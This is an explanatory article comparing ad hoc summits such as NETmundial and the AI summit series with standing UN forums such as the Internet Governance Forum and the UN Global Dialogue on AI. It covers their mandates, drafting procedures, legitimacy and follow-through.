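# Ad hoc summits and standing UN forums in the governance of the internet and AI

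## What is being compared, and how did the question arise?

Ad hoc summits and standing UN forums are two kinds of international meeting at which governments, usually together with companies, engineers and campaign groups, try to agree on how to handle a new technology. A summit can produce a finished text within months of the alarm that prompted it, but it then disbands. A UN forum meets every year, whether or not there is a new alarm, but may have no power to decide anything. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a two-day summit on governing the internet, although the UN already had a forum on that subject, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Governments worried about artificial intelligence now face much the same choice between holding a summit and using a UN forum.

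### The terms

An ad hoc summit is a meeting that a host or small group of hosts calls for one occasion, with no standing mandate and with rules made for that meeting. NETmundial fits this definition closely. *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016) found that the organisers settled much of the procedure as problems came up and documented little of how they had done it.

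A summit series is a set of summits that recur under successive hosts without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. The AI summits are one such series, which began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Each host has passed the job to another with little ceremony. At the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, for example, the Swiss president announced that Geneva would host the next summit in 2027 (digitalswitzerland, *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is to follow in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

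A standing forum has a continuing mandate, a secretariat and regular meetings. The IGF has met every year since 2006.

A mandate is a body's written authority, which sets out what it may do, who gave it the task and for how long. One example is Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). In it, the Assembly created a Scientific Panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and write one summary report a year, and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, which meets annually for up to two days. The Assembly limited both to non-military AI.

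An outcome document is a text that a meeting adopts in the name of its participants, such as the NETmundial Multistakeholder Statement of 24 April 2014. A meeting can adopt one even if some participants object. Russia, India and Cuba all voiced dissent at NETmundial's closing session, as Brown and colleagues note, and so did ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group speaking for some of the civil society participants. A chair's summary carries less weight because only the chair has agreed to it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the first Global Dialogue produced a summary of this kind, an 18-page document that its two co-chairs published in September 2026, two months after the meeting.

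The last two terms, multilateral and multistakeholder, name the sides of an old dispute. In a multilateral process, only governments decide. At a 2012 conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, governments voted on a revised treaty, and no one else had a vote. A multistakeholder process is open to governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics, who all take part in the work. The IGF is multistakeholder in this sense, but some advocates want more than participation. Mueller and Wagner, in *Finding a Formula for Brazil*, point out that the strongest form of the multistakeholder model goes beyond consultation and is supposed to share decision-making power with people who represent no state. The IGF can't meet that standard because it has no decision-making power.

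### The fight over the internet's central registries

Most of the internet has no central authority, but a few parts of it need one. A name such as un.org has to lead to the same place from anywhere in the world, so somebody must keep a single authoritative list of top-level domains (such as .com, .org and .br). Somebody must also make sure that no two networks receive the same numeric addresses. The work of keeping these central registries is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, has been responsible for it since 1998.

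According to Mueller and Wagner, US officials wanted private organizations to run the registries under contract, without a treaty or an intergovernmental body, and in June 1998 they invited a private corporation to come forward. Interested people then held meetings around the world to design the new body by consensus, but they failed. A private bargain between the engineer Jon Postel, the company that ran .com and the US Commerce Department settled the design of ICANN instead. ICANN's designers deliberately kept governments out of decision-making positions, but Europeans insisted on an advisory committee for governments and got one.

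The US Commerce Department had to approve any change to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains. That amounted to a veto over more than 250 domains, including those of other countries, and no other government had an equivalent power. InternetNews' *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS* recalls that US officials had earlier pledged to give up this power. How Washington used the veto mattered little, because every country's part of the internet depended on a list that the US could refuse to change.

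The quarrel became public at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. The summit was originally meant to promote telecommunications in poorer countries. According to Mueller and Wagner, developing countries and Europeans used it to challenge ICANN's legitimacy. Civil society groups also came, and objected that an intergovernmental summit shut them out.

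Leaders at Geneva could not agree on who should run the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a study group. The Working Group on Internet Governance met four times between November 2004 and June 2005. It could not agree either, and offered four possible models. According to Nextgov's *U.N. committee addresses Internet governance* (2005), one would have strengthened ICANN's governmental committee and another would have replaced it with a global internet council. The members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, as Pinsent Masons' *Internet governance four ideas no consensus* reports, and they proposed a global forum where everyone could talk.

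On 30 June 2005, before the report came out, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced in *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) that the United States would "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes" to the root zone file. This left the country nearly alone. Shortly before the negotiations ended, however, US diplomats persuaded the European Union to shift its position, which made a compromise possible.

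The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) gave each side something. It left ICANN and US oversight in place. For governments that disliked both, it stated that policy authority over internet-related public issues is "the sovereign right of States" and promised "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let all governments act on an equal footing in international internet policy, though not in day-to-day technical matters. Nobody defined this process much further. The agenda also provided for the IGF, a new discussion forum with no oversight function and no power to bind anyone. Paragraph 73 kept both of the rival adjectives, saying the forum was to be "multilateral, multi-stakeholder, democratic and transparent".

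The Internet Governance Project, a research group that Mueller co-founded, describes this bargain as a diplomatic compromise that hid a conflict between two models of governance without resolving it. The group has a stake in the argument, since it favours governance by non-state bodies and campaigned in 2025 to end the WSIS process. But the text of the Tunis Agenda supports this reading, as does the fact that a UN working group on enhanced cooperation met from 2016 to 2018 without leading to substantive action. Mueller and Wagner go further and argue that the IGF's main function was to stop other institutions from governing the internet. That is harder to establish, because a forum can have this effect without anyone having planned it.

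### Snowden reopens the dispute

The compromise more or less held for eight years. In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed the scale of the agency's surveillance. Brazilians learned that the NSA had targeted their state oil company, Petrobras, and the phone and email of their president, Dilma Rousseff. On 24 September Rousseff denounced the spying before the UN General Assembly.

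The disclosures damaged trust in the United States as the internet's caretaker, although the scandal had little to do with ICANN and reading a president's email does not require control of the root zone file. The people who ran the internet's technical bodies feared that the blame would spread to them. On 7 October the heads of ICANN, the main internet standards organisations and the five regional address registries issued a joint statement from Montevideo. They condemned the surveillance and called for the globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, which meant loosening their ties to Washington.

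ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, then made an unplanned trip to Brasília. The communications minister, who wanted the ITU to handle such matters, at first kept him from meeting the president. Chehadé did meet President Rousseff on 9 October, and she then announced on Twitter that Brazil would host an international summit the following April.

Mueller and Wagner, writing before the summit, saw this as a break in alliances that had held since 2003. China, Russia, South Africa and Brazil, among others, had wanted governments in charge. The United States, Europe, Japan, the technical bodies, most large internet companies and, usually, civil society had opposed them. Now Brazil was moving towards the multistakeholder camp, and ICANN was showing that it would bargain with its critics. Business groups inside ICANN complained that Chehadé had done all this without asking them.

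The announcement came less than two weeks before the IGF's annual meeting in Bali. Although the IGF was already a standing forum with a mandate to discuss internet governance, Brazil and ICANN preferred to create a new meeting. They wanted written principles and an institutional plan, and little in the IGF's record suggested that it would produce them. According to Brown and colleagues, participants in Bali questioned Chehadé and the Brazilian delegation about the new meeting.

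The original grievance ended in 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of the IANA functions, but disagreement continued over whether governments alone or everyone should decide.

### The same choice for AI

With AI, both kinds of meeting are running at once. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted summits, while UN member states promised a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue in September 2024 and created them eleven months later. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes about six weeks in the summer of 2026 in which G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives at Évian, the Global Dialogue and a separate ITU summit met in Geneva, and 29 countries signed up in Shanghai to a new World AI Cooperation Organization promoted by China. Few foreign ministries can give all of these equal attention. A summit's host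 can limit who is invited, whereas every state attends the UN on formally equal terms. The Center on International Cooperation, a policy institute at New York University, argues that this universality is the UN's strength, but concedes that it also makes substantive agreement harder to reach.

| Date | Event | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November 2005 | Governments at Tunis end the WSIS dispute with a compromise and ask for the IGF | UN summit |
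| October–November 2006 | The IGF meets for the first time, in Athens | Standing forum |
| September–October 2013 | Rousseff denounces NSA spying at the UN, then announces a summit in Brazil | Reaction to a crisis |
| 23–24 April 2014 | NETmundial meets in São Paulo and adopts its statement | Ad hoc summit |
| 2016 | The US government gives up oversight of the IANA functions | National decision |
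| November 2023 | The first AI summit meets at Bletchley Park | Summit series |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which promises two UN bodies on AI | UN decision |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | UN decision |
| 17 December 2025 | The General Assembly makes the IGF a permanent UN forum | UN decision |
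| February 2026 | The fourth AI summit meets in New Delhi | Summit series |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva | UN forum |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York | UN forum |
| 21–22 June 2027 | The fifth AI summit is due to meet in Geneva | Summit series |
| September 2027 | UN review of the Global Digital Compact, which may decide the future of both AI bodies | UN decision |

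Sources disagree on the last date, that of the review. Tanner and colleagues place it in May 2027, alongside the second Dialogue, while the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives September. September fits resolution 79/325 better, because the resolution assigns the review to the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens that month.

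### Blurred categories, and three tests

The categories are less distinct than the right-hand column of the table suggests. WSIS was a summit, but its most durable product was a standing forum. At Tunis, governments asked the Secretary-General to examine within five years whether that forum should continue, and it became permanent only after two decades. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces a schedule of preparatory events and public consultations similar to those for a UN conference.

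The Global Dialogue is nominally annual, but the General Assembly fixed arrangements only for 2026 and 2027 and left anything further to the review, so no meeting after May 2027 is certain. The AI summits have no mandate from anyone, yet they already have a host for 2028. Permanence is therefore a matter of degree, and being a UN forum does not guarantee it.

How a meeting does on three tests matters more than its label. One test is legitimacy, meaning whether the people and governments that the result affects, including those that did not attend, have good reason to accept it. They may accept it because of who took part, how the decisions were made, or whether the result works.

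Another is freedom from control by the convenor, whoever calls the meeting and so controls the invitations, the agenda, the drafting or the follow-up. The convenor may be a state, a company, a technical body such as ICANN or an office of the UN. Some control is unavoidable, since somebody has to arrange the meeting and write the first draft. Control becomes capture when the convenor uses it to make the result serve its own interests rather than those of the participants as a whole.

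The last thing to compare is follow-through, meaning what participants and other institutions do afterwards because of what the meeting agreed. Causation is the hardest part to establish. For example, the United States gave up its oversight of the IANA functions two years after NETmundial, but the order of events alone doesn't show how much the summit contributed to that decision.

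## How did NETmundial agree a text in six months?

The organisers spent the first four months after Rousseff's announcement in October 2013 mostly setting up committees. The text took about ten weeks, from the call for written contributions on 14 February 2014 to the closing session on 24 April.

### Partners and committees

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) and a new coalition called 1net organised the meeting. CGI.br was an established national body with ten members from government and eleven from outside it. Its members were used to making internet policy together, so Brazil had a working model to copy. 1net had launched at the IGF in Bali that October, and its main job was to find people from outside Brazil and outside government to sit on the committees. CGI.br, ICANN and the other technical bodies paid for the meeting. According to Brown and colleagues, Brazilian officials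 and the technical bodies designed the committees together.

| Committee | Members | Job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-Level Multistakeholder Committee | Brazil's communications minister as chair, 12 government representatives, 12 people from outside government, 2 from international organisations | Win political support and review the text |
| Executive Multistakeholder Committee | 8 Brazilians named by CGI.br, 8 people chosen through 1net, 1 UN official, and later one member each from Egypt's government and the European Commission | Set the agenda, select participants and write the draft |
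| Logistics and Organisational Committee | 3 from the Brazilian government, 2 from CGI.br, 1 from ICANN, 1 from 1net | Venue, funding and remote participation |
| Council of Governmental Advisors | Any government that wished to join, with China, Portugal and Australia as co-chairs | Pass on governments' proposals and comments |

Virgílio Almeida, who ran information technology policy at Brazil's science ministry, chaired the meeting. He had four co-chairs, one each from civil society, business, academia and the technical community, the last being Chehadé of ICANN.

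The executive committee did most of the work and met eight times. The high-level committee met in person only twice, in Barcelona in February and on the last afternoon in São Paulo. Only the five people in the secretariat worked on the event full time.

### From 188 submissions to one draft

Anyone could send in a contribution through the website between 14 February and 8 March, and 188 arrived from 46 countries. Of these, 65 dealt with principles for governing the internet, 69 with a "roadmap" for reforming its institutions, and 54 with both. Thirty-one came from the United States and 16 from Brazil, with no more than seven from any other country. Joana Varon, who sat on the logistics committee, reports in Drake and Price's essay collection *Beyond NETmundial* (2014) that civil society sent 31 per cent of the contributions, companies 23 per cent and governments 15 per cent.

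On 14 March, six days after the call closed, the US government announced that it intended to give up its oversight of the IANA functions. This made the drafters' job much easier, because they could write about how the handover should work and no longer had to address whether it should happen, a question on which negotiators had failed to agree in 2003 and 2005.

The executive committee split into two groups, one for each half of the text. The committee included the issues that many contributions had raised and tried to word them so that people could agree. A paragraph went into the draft only if every committee member accepted it and the committee thought the full meeting probably would too. The committee never published these guidelines, so contributors could not tell why a proposal had been left out.

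Markus Kummer, a former head of the IGF secretariat who co-chaired NETmundial's sessions on principles, writes in the same collection that the drafters looked for common ground and ignored outliers. He contrasts this with ordinary negotiations between governments, where each delegate adds a favourite subject to the text and any one of them can hold up the result. Proposals at NETmundial needed support to be included, and a lone objector had no formal way to block one.

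The executive committee sent its draft to the high-level committee, whose members commented individually and took no common position. WikiLeaks published a version while it was still circulating. From 15 to 21 April, the public could comment on each paragraph of the official draft and read everyone else's comments. Brazil had used a similar online process to write its Marco Civil, a law on internet users' rights.

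In that week 280 contributors left 1,370 comments. Of these, 832 were on the principles, 498 on the roadmap and 40 on the introduction. People who described themselves as civil society wrote 584 comments, those from the private sector 342 and those from governments 147, though nobody checked these affiliations.

The secretariat published a summary of the online comments on 22 April, the day before the meeting opened. The executive committee had only that day to consider them, and it did not revise the draft. Participants in São Paulo therefore worked from the text of 14 April, and the drafters dealt with the online comments and the speeches from the floor at the same time.

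### Two days in São Paulo

More people wanted to come than the venue could hold, so the executive committee limited each organisation to five places and most governments to two, or three if they sent a minister. 1,229 people from 97 countries took part. The share who worked for governments is less clear. Brown and colleagues give 38.5 per cent, from a presentation by Almeida in June 2014, but at the NETmundial *Closing Session* (2014) Almeida had spoken of more than 900 participants, 19 per cent of them from government.

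Ceremonies and panels took up much of the two days, leaving about eight hours to discuss the text in four working sessions, two on the principles and two on the roadmap. The panel that introduced these sessions overran, so India's delegate, who had been due to speak in it, had to wait until the next session began, as the transcript of NETmundial's *Working Session 1* (2014) shows.

Under the rules that NETmundial (2014) announced on 20 April, the hall had four microphones: one for governments and international organisations, one for companies, one for civil society, and one shared by academics and engineers. The floor passed from one microphone to the next, then to two remote participants. Government ministers had to queue like anyone else, and each speaker had two minutes. In most UN meetings, governments speak first and for longer, and others speak at the end if at all.

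The organisers expected six or seven rounds in each session, or roughly 150 speaking slots over the two days. More than 1,200 people in the hall shared these with others at 33 remote hubs in 23 countries. Towards the end the chairs cut each slot to 90 seconds.

Such short slots left little room for general speeches, particularly as speakers were asked under the rules to address a specific part of the draft. Some read out replacement wording. In NETmundial's *Working Session 4* (2014), for example, a speaker from ARTICLE 19 read a joint civil society amendment to paragraph 35 to call mass surveillance a violation of a fundamental human right, but the drafters did not adopt it.

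After the working sessions, two drafting groups met in a separate room, one for each half of the text. They consisted of the sessions' chairs and five advisers for each half, drawn from governments, the UN and the other groups. These dozen or so people did the writing, and only they were supposed to speak, but anyone could come in and watch the changes appear on a screen.

The rule did not hold completely. One adviser began conferring with observers from his own stakeholder group, so the chairs let the drafters consult observers from other groups as well. People following online were shut out of the drafting sessions, which had neither translation nor remote access.

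Each group of advisers included a Brazilian official. Brown and colleagues particularly stress the presence of a trained diplomat who could supply "agreed language", wording that governments had already accepted in other forums. Delegates can accept such wording without asking their governments for new instructions, and will find it awkward to oppose. One example is the text on "enhanced cooperation", the vague promise made to governments at Tunis. The April draft called for enhanced cooperation without saying where the phrase came from. The final version added "as referred to in the Tunis Agenda", which tied it to a text governments had adopted in 2005.

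The high-level committee then reviewed the text and made a few late changes. The closing session was due to start at 17:00, but the final version is marked 19:31. Two members of the organising committees read the whole document aloud, and Almeida proposed that the meeting accept it by acclamation. The audience stood and applauded. He announced only after the applause that Russia, India, Cuba and a civil society speaker had asked for the floor.

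The objections went on the record only after the meeting had adopted the text, so they did not block it. Kummer compares the result to the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group can settle a question when there is a general sense of agreement, even if some members still object. There is no fixed threshold, although under IETF guidance 51 per cent is too little.

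### What the statement contains

The opening of the statement describes it as non-binding, and Almeida repeated the point before the reading. Nobody had to sign or ratify it. This made agreement easier, since a government that disliked a paragraph could let it pass without taking on any legal duty.

The first part sets out principles. It applies existing human rights law to the internet, including freedom of expression and association, privacy, and access for people with disabilities. It also calls for an unfragmented network and open technical standards. Other principles are that decisions should be made openly, with everyone affected able to take part, and by consensus "to the extent possible". The April draft did not include that qualification.

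The second part, the roadmap, is mostly about institutions. Its main requests are these:

- The UN should strengthen the IGF by the end of 2015, with a mandate longer than five years, stable funding, work between the annual meetings, and "creative ways" of producing recommendations.
- The handover of the IANA functions should be open to people outside ICANN's own community, and should aim to finish by September 2015.
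- ICANN should move faster towards becoming a global organisation, with accountability mechanisms that others can verify.
- All organisations that help govern the internet should publish regular reports on their transparency, accountability and inclusiveness.

Surveillance had prompted the meeting, but the statement's wording on it is cautious. It says that mass and arbitrary surveillance undermines trust in the internet, and calls for a review of surveillance laws and practices so that they respect privacy. It does not describe mass surveillance as unlawful in itself. Digital Watch's *Internet governance in April 2014* (2014) reported that observers saw this mild wording as a win for the United States and its allies.

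The drafters also added wording that some participants wanted and others disliked. The April draft gave everyone a right to share information on the internet, and the final text made that right "consistent with the rights of authors and creators". In a new paragraph, the drafters supported limits on the legal liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's material, but asked these companies to cooperate against illegal activity.

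The text ended with a list of four subjects for further discussion: the roles of different groups and what "equal footing" means, legal jurisdiction, ways to measure whether institutions follow the principles, and net neutrality. The list helped the meeting finish because participants who could not agree on a subject could still agree to discuss it elsewhere.

### How net neutrality dropped out

Net neutrality is the principle that network operators should not block, slow or favour traffic according to who sent it or which service it belongs to. Its supporters had good reason to expect it in the statement. Rousseff had named it as one of five principles in her UN speech of September 2013, and at NETmundial's opening she signed the Marco Civil, which protects it in Brazilian law.

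The draft that NETmundial opened for comment did not use the term, but it contained much of the idea. A paragraph on the internet's architecture called for "equal technical treatment of all protocols and data". It also recognised "technical management principles" for running networks efficiently, which gave operators some room to treat traffic differently.

Civil society groups asked for a separate item naming net neutrality as a principle, in comments on the draft published by Best Bits, a civil society network. Telecommunications companies opposed this. Intellectual Property Watch's *Consensus on principles difficult to bake into two day NETmundial* (2014) quoted an observer describing a fierce debate behind the scenes about softening the language to please them.

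The final statement left out both the separate item and the phrase about equal treatment. Its paragraph on architecture upheld only "the end-to-end nature of the open Internet". In another paragraph, the call for data to flow freely gained the words "regardless of the lawful content". This added some protection, but it was narrower than the draft's. An operator that slowed down all internet phone calls, regardless of their content, would have breached the draft's wording but arguably not the final text.

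Net neutrality itself moved to the list of points for further discussion. At the closing session, the person reading the text aloud said only "net neutrality" and went on to the next heading. The published statement adds three sentences under that item, which record "diverging views" on whether to include the term and recommend that forums such as the next IGF take up the subject. In a note dated 25 April, the secretariat explained that the executive committee had negotiated these sentences and the high-level committee had approved them, but there had been no time to insert them before the closing ceremony.

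The audience had therefore applauded a slightly different text from the current one. This did little harm because the statement was non-binding, though it would be a serious defect in a treaty. The discrepancy also shows how close to the deadline the drafters were working. The IGF took up network neutrality in Istanbul that September, in a main session called *Towards a Common Understanding of Network Neutrality* (2014).

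### What a standing body could copy

Much of NETmundial's method would work in a body that meets every year, and some of it already has. In 2015 the IGF used the same online commenting system to prepare a paper on connecting more people to the internet, and had participants queue at separate microphones in one of its main sessions. The UN has moved in this direction too. UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Virtual Stakeholder Consultations* (2025) put governments and other groups on one speakers' list, with three minutes each, for a consultation on 14 November 2025 during the 20-year review of WSIS. An annual body could also draft in front of observers and have a diplomat on hand to supply agreed language, but only if it has a text to write.

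The drafters' freedom to ignore outlying positions is harder to transfer to the UN. NETmundial had no member states and no settled rules of procedure, so a government whose proposal was dropped had no formal way to contest it. In a UN body, it could invoke the rules, and if it lost, it could raise the matter again the following year or when the body's budget or mandate came up for renewal.

Adoption by acclamation depended even more on the occasion. Varon recalls that members of the high-level committee had reservations about the final text, including its omission of net neutrality, but felt pressure to end on a celebratory note. They could not postpone the decision to a second session, and if they had held out, six months of work would probably have produced no statement. Members of a forum that will meet again next year know they can put off a disputed text with little harm.

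A standing body can still work by rough consensus. The IETF does so routinely, but its engineers have accepted that the group may go ahead over their objections. Governments in the UN have mostly not accepted this. At NETmundial they went along with it for two days, to produce a non-binding text. Ten years later NETmundial+10 (2024), again held in São Paulo, produced another statement, and its preamble again described the text as the non-binding outcome of an open process.

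## Why does the IGF not adopt agreed texts, and what has permanence given it?

The IGF's mandate allows it to make recommendations, but the forum has no members to vote on them, and the people who run it prefer not to negotiate. The UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent in December 2025 without changing either.

### What the mandate allows

In paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) gave the IGF twelve tasks. Most involve discussing public policy, helping other bodies exchange views, sharing good practice or publishing the proceedings. Two go beyond discussion and sharing information. The forum is to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations" (paragraph 72(g)). It is also to assess how well internet governance follows the WSIS principles (paragraph 72(i)), which could have meant judging the conduct of bodies such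 as ICANN.

Under paragraph 77, the IGF has no oversight function, can't replace any existing institution, and has no part in the technical or day-to-day running of the internet. It is to be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

The IGF is free to adopt an agreed text if it is non-binding, as the NETmundial statement was. But it lacks a procedure for doing so, because the Tunis Agenda does not settle who decides when a recommendation is appropriate or whose agreement would count as the forum's. NETmundial's organisers improvised a procedure, and the IGF's organisers could have tried something similar.

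The IGF's limits suited both sides of the Tunis bargain. A forum without oversight powers was no threat to ICANN, which suited those who, according to the Internet Governance Project, had resisted UN control of the internet. Governments that wanted more control could hope to gain it through "enhanced cooperation", whereas a strong IGF would have given companies and campaigners a share in decisions that these governments considered theirs.

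BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* reports that the 2005 drafts kept the forum proposal separate from the proposals for oversight bodies. If so, the forum's limits were part of its design rather than a late concession, though this does not show which delegations insisted on them.

### The case for not negotiating

Supporters of the IGF argue that people speak more freely when no decision can follow. According to a description of the forum in Park Indymedia's *IGF Delegation Readings* (2021), participants can take up an issue without worrying that a decision will go against their interests. An official in a negotiation has instructions, and a concession is hard to take back. When no text is being negotiated, the same official can admit that a policy is failing or try out an idea that the ministry hasn't approved.

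This is plausible, but the lack of agreed texts has drawbacks. A ministry short of money has little reason to send anyone senior to a meeting where it can neither win nor lose anything. Talk can stay vague when there is no draft to amend. Frankness also depends on how freely the host country lets people speak, whatever the forum's rules on decisions.

People close to the IGF still disagree about whether it should produce recommendations. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) summarises a webinar that one of the forum's working groups held on 2 April 2026. At the webinar, Jordan Carter, from the body that runs Australia's .au domain, suggested an experiment in which willing participants would develop recommendations on one or two topics a year. Craig Stanley-Adamson, a British government official, wanted outcomes that were clearer and easier to act on, but no formal decisions or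 recommendations.

Later that month, experts convened in New York by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) took a position close to the British one. According to UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), they wanted the forum to produce more policy-relevant outputs "while maintaining its non-negotiating nature". They suggested a one-year trial of "policy labs", small groups that would study an emerging issue quickly and publish options for dealing with it. The forum's refusal to negotiate is therefore deliberate, and many of its supporters would defend it even if they could rewrite the mandate.

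### How the forum works

The UN Secretary-General convenes the IGF and appoints the 40 members of its Multistakeholder Advisory Group, who come from governments, companies, civil society, universities and the technical community. They plan the annual meeting's programme, and about a third change each year. Anyone can suggest themes or propose a session. According to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), the group and its working groups met more than twenty times to prepare the 2025 meeting. For that year the Secretary-General suspended the usual rotation and chose all 40 from past members of the group and of the 2005 Working Group on Internet Governance, because he wanted experienced people for the 20-year review of WSIS.

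Since 2022 the forum has had a Leadership Panel of ten appointed members, whose job includes taking the forum's ideas to bodies that can make decisions. The secretariat works in Geneva under DESA.

Much of the IGF's work takes place between the annual meetings. The Internet Governance Forum describes four main kinds of activity in its own account of itself:

| Activity | Who runs it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
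| Best practice forums | Open groups that the advisory group supervises, usually choosing topics year by year | Spam, cybersecurity, local content |
| Dynamic coalitions | Self-organised groups that work for several years; 32 were active in February 2026 | Child safety online, access for people with disabilities |
| Policy networks | Experts and practitioners working on priorities that the advisory group sets | AI, internet fragmentation, the environment |
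| National, regional and youth forums | Independent organisers who follow the IGF's principles; the secretariat recognised more than 178 in February 2026 | Forums in Germany and Lebanon |

After each annual meeting the chair publishes a summary. Since 2017 the IGF has also published "messages", which set out the main points of the discussions by theme. In 2025 these came from the reports of individual sessions. The messages look a little like an outcome document, but participants do not adopt them, so a government that ignores one has not broken an agreement.

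Donors pay for the IGF's secretariat through a trust fund, which received $2.42 million in voluntary contributions in 2025 and spent $1.90 million, according to the United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026). The spending included $1.17 million on staff and other personnel and $377,000 on travel. The host country separately pays most of the cost of the annual meeting.

The fund ended the year with $3.25 million available, enough for about twenty months at the 2025 rate of spending. But donors can stop giving, so it is risky for the secretariat to create permanent posts or take on work that will last for years.

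### Does it change anything?

Most of the IGF's published figures measure activity. More than 9,000 people took part in the 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, which had over 260 sessions. That is a good turnout for a meeting that makes no decisions, but it doesn't show that any policy changed as a result. In its own account, the IGF says it has shaped decisions throughout the world, but the passage on its impact names none of them.

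Some of the sharpest complaints that the IGF is a talking shop come from people who take part in it. David Souter, an expert on technology and development who gave the keynote at the April webinar, asked how much the IGF influences thinking in major governments, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization or the boardrooms of technology companies. Wout de Natris, who works in one of the dynamic coalitions, said that the documents produced between meetings are little known and rarely influence policy. Neither was reporting a measurement, but both have every reason to want the forum to succeed, so their doubts carry some weight.

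Defenders reply that the IGF influences policy indirectly. Cassa and Esterhuysen call it a "probouleutic" forum, meaning one that deliberates before others decide. An official might hear about a problem in a workshop, raise it at home the following year and help draft a law two years after that, without ever citing the IGF. Counting references to IGF documents would miss this influence. Interviews might reveal it, but it would be hard to separate from the influence of the reports, lobbyists and other conferences the official also encountered.

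The reply is reasonable, but one could use it equally well to defend a forum with no influence. It needs support from specific cases in which someone has traced an idea from an IGF session to a decision elsewhere.

The best evidence that the IGF has had an indirect effect is the spread of national and regional forums. Nobody was obliged to set them up, so the people who did evidently thought the IGF's format worth copying. The General Assembly credits these forums with improving discussion in a majority of member states. Their large number doesn't show whether they have changed national policy.

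In April 2026, twenty years after the first IGF meeting, the experts DESA convened were still advising the forum to develop ways of measuring its impact. They proposed tracking its convening power, its contribution to policy dialogue, the engagement of different groups and the skills participants gain. Some of these would again measure activity rather than impact. The experts also suggested finding out what people who attended on fellowships did afterwards, which comes closer to measuring an effect.

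Carter proposed a more direct approach, in which a session at the 2026 meeting would set out the options and trade-offs on one concrete issue, such as age limits for social media, and be explicitly linked to later policy processes. Researchers could then check whether any government used the result.

### From a five-year trial to permanence

The IGF began with a five-year mandate. The General Assembly renewed it in December 2010 for another five years, and in December 2015 for ten. Governments could have ended or reshaped the forum at each renewal.

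The IGF's permanent mandate came out of the 20-year review of WSIS. The UN ambassadors of Albania and Kenya led the negotiations among governments. According to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, a compromise draft met objections a few days before the deadline, and the President of the General Assembly had to intervene. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 without a vote on 17 December 2025.

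The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), as the resolution is called, contains four main provisions on the IGF:

- The IGF becomes a permanent forum of the UN, with its secretariat in DESA and "appropriate staffing and resources".
- The IGF is to report its outcomes to other UN bodies, which should take them into account in their own work.
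- The IGF should work on setting up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".
- The Secretary-General may submit a proposal for sustainable funding during the Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026.

The request to other UN bodies gives the IGF's messages a formal route to institutions that can act on them, but those institutions are still not required to act. The resolution gives the IGF no new power to make decisions.

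The dialogue among governments was a compromise. The Internet Governance Project reports that some members of the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries at the UN, wanted a separate forum for governments only. In the UN General Assembly's draft of 13 December, negotiators instead asked the IGF to work on "a segment" for governments, open to everyone else. The final text dropped the word "segment", which would probably have meant a distinct part of the programme, so the organisers can choose almost any form for the dialogue.

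Permanence also changes the IGF's legal position. In a paper from an earlier UN working group, available on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, DESA took the view that the IGF was not strictly a UN body. Governments at Tunis had asked the Secretary-General, not the UN as an organisation, to convene the forum, so DESA thought it could not receive money from the UN's regular budget without a new resolution. Resolution 80/173 appears to remove that obstacle, although it does not promise any particular sum.

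### Victory or absorption?

Many of the IGF's supporters were delighted by the decision. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, called it "a significant victory" in a post on the society's blog, *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025). He argued that the forum could now plan its programme and finances for the long term.

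Mueller's Internet Governance Project was more doubtful. Its campaign against the WSIS process had aimed partly to let the IGF leave the UN and become an independent institution like ICANN. It believes the UN has now absorbed the forum, and that a discussion non-state bodies had hoped to run themselves has become an official function of the UN bureaucracy. The group asks whether the IGF will make the UN more open to other participants or the UN will make internet governance more a matter for governments.

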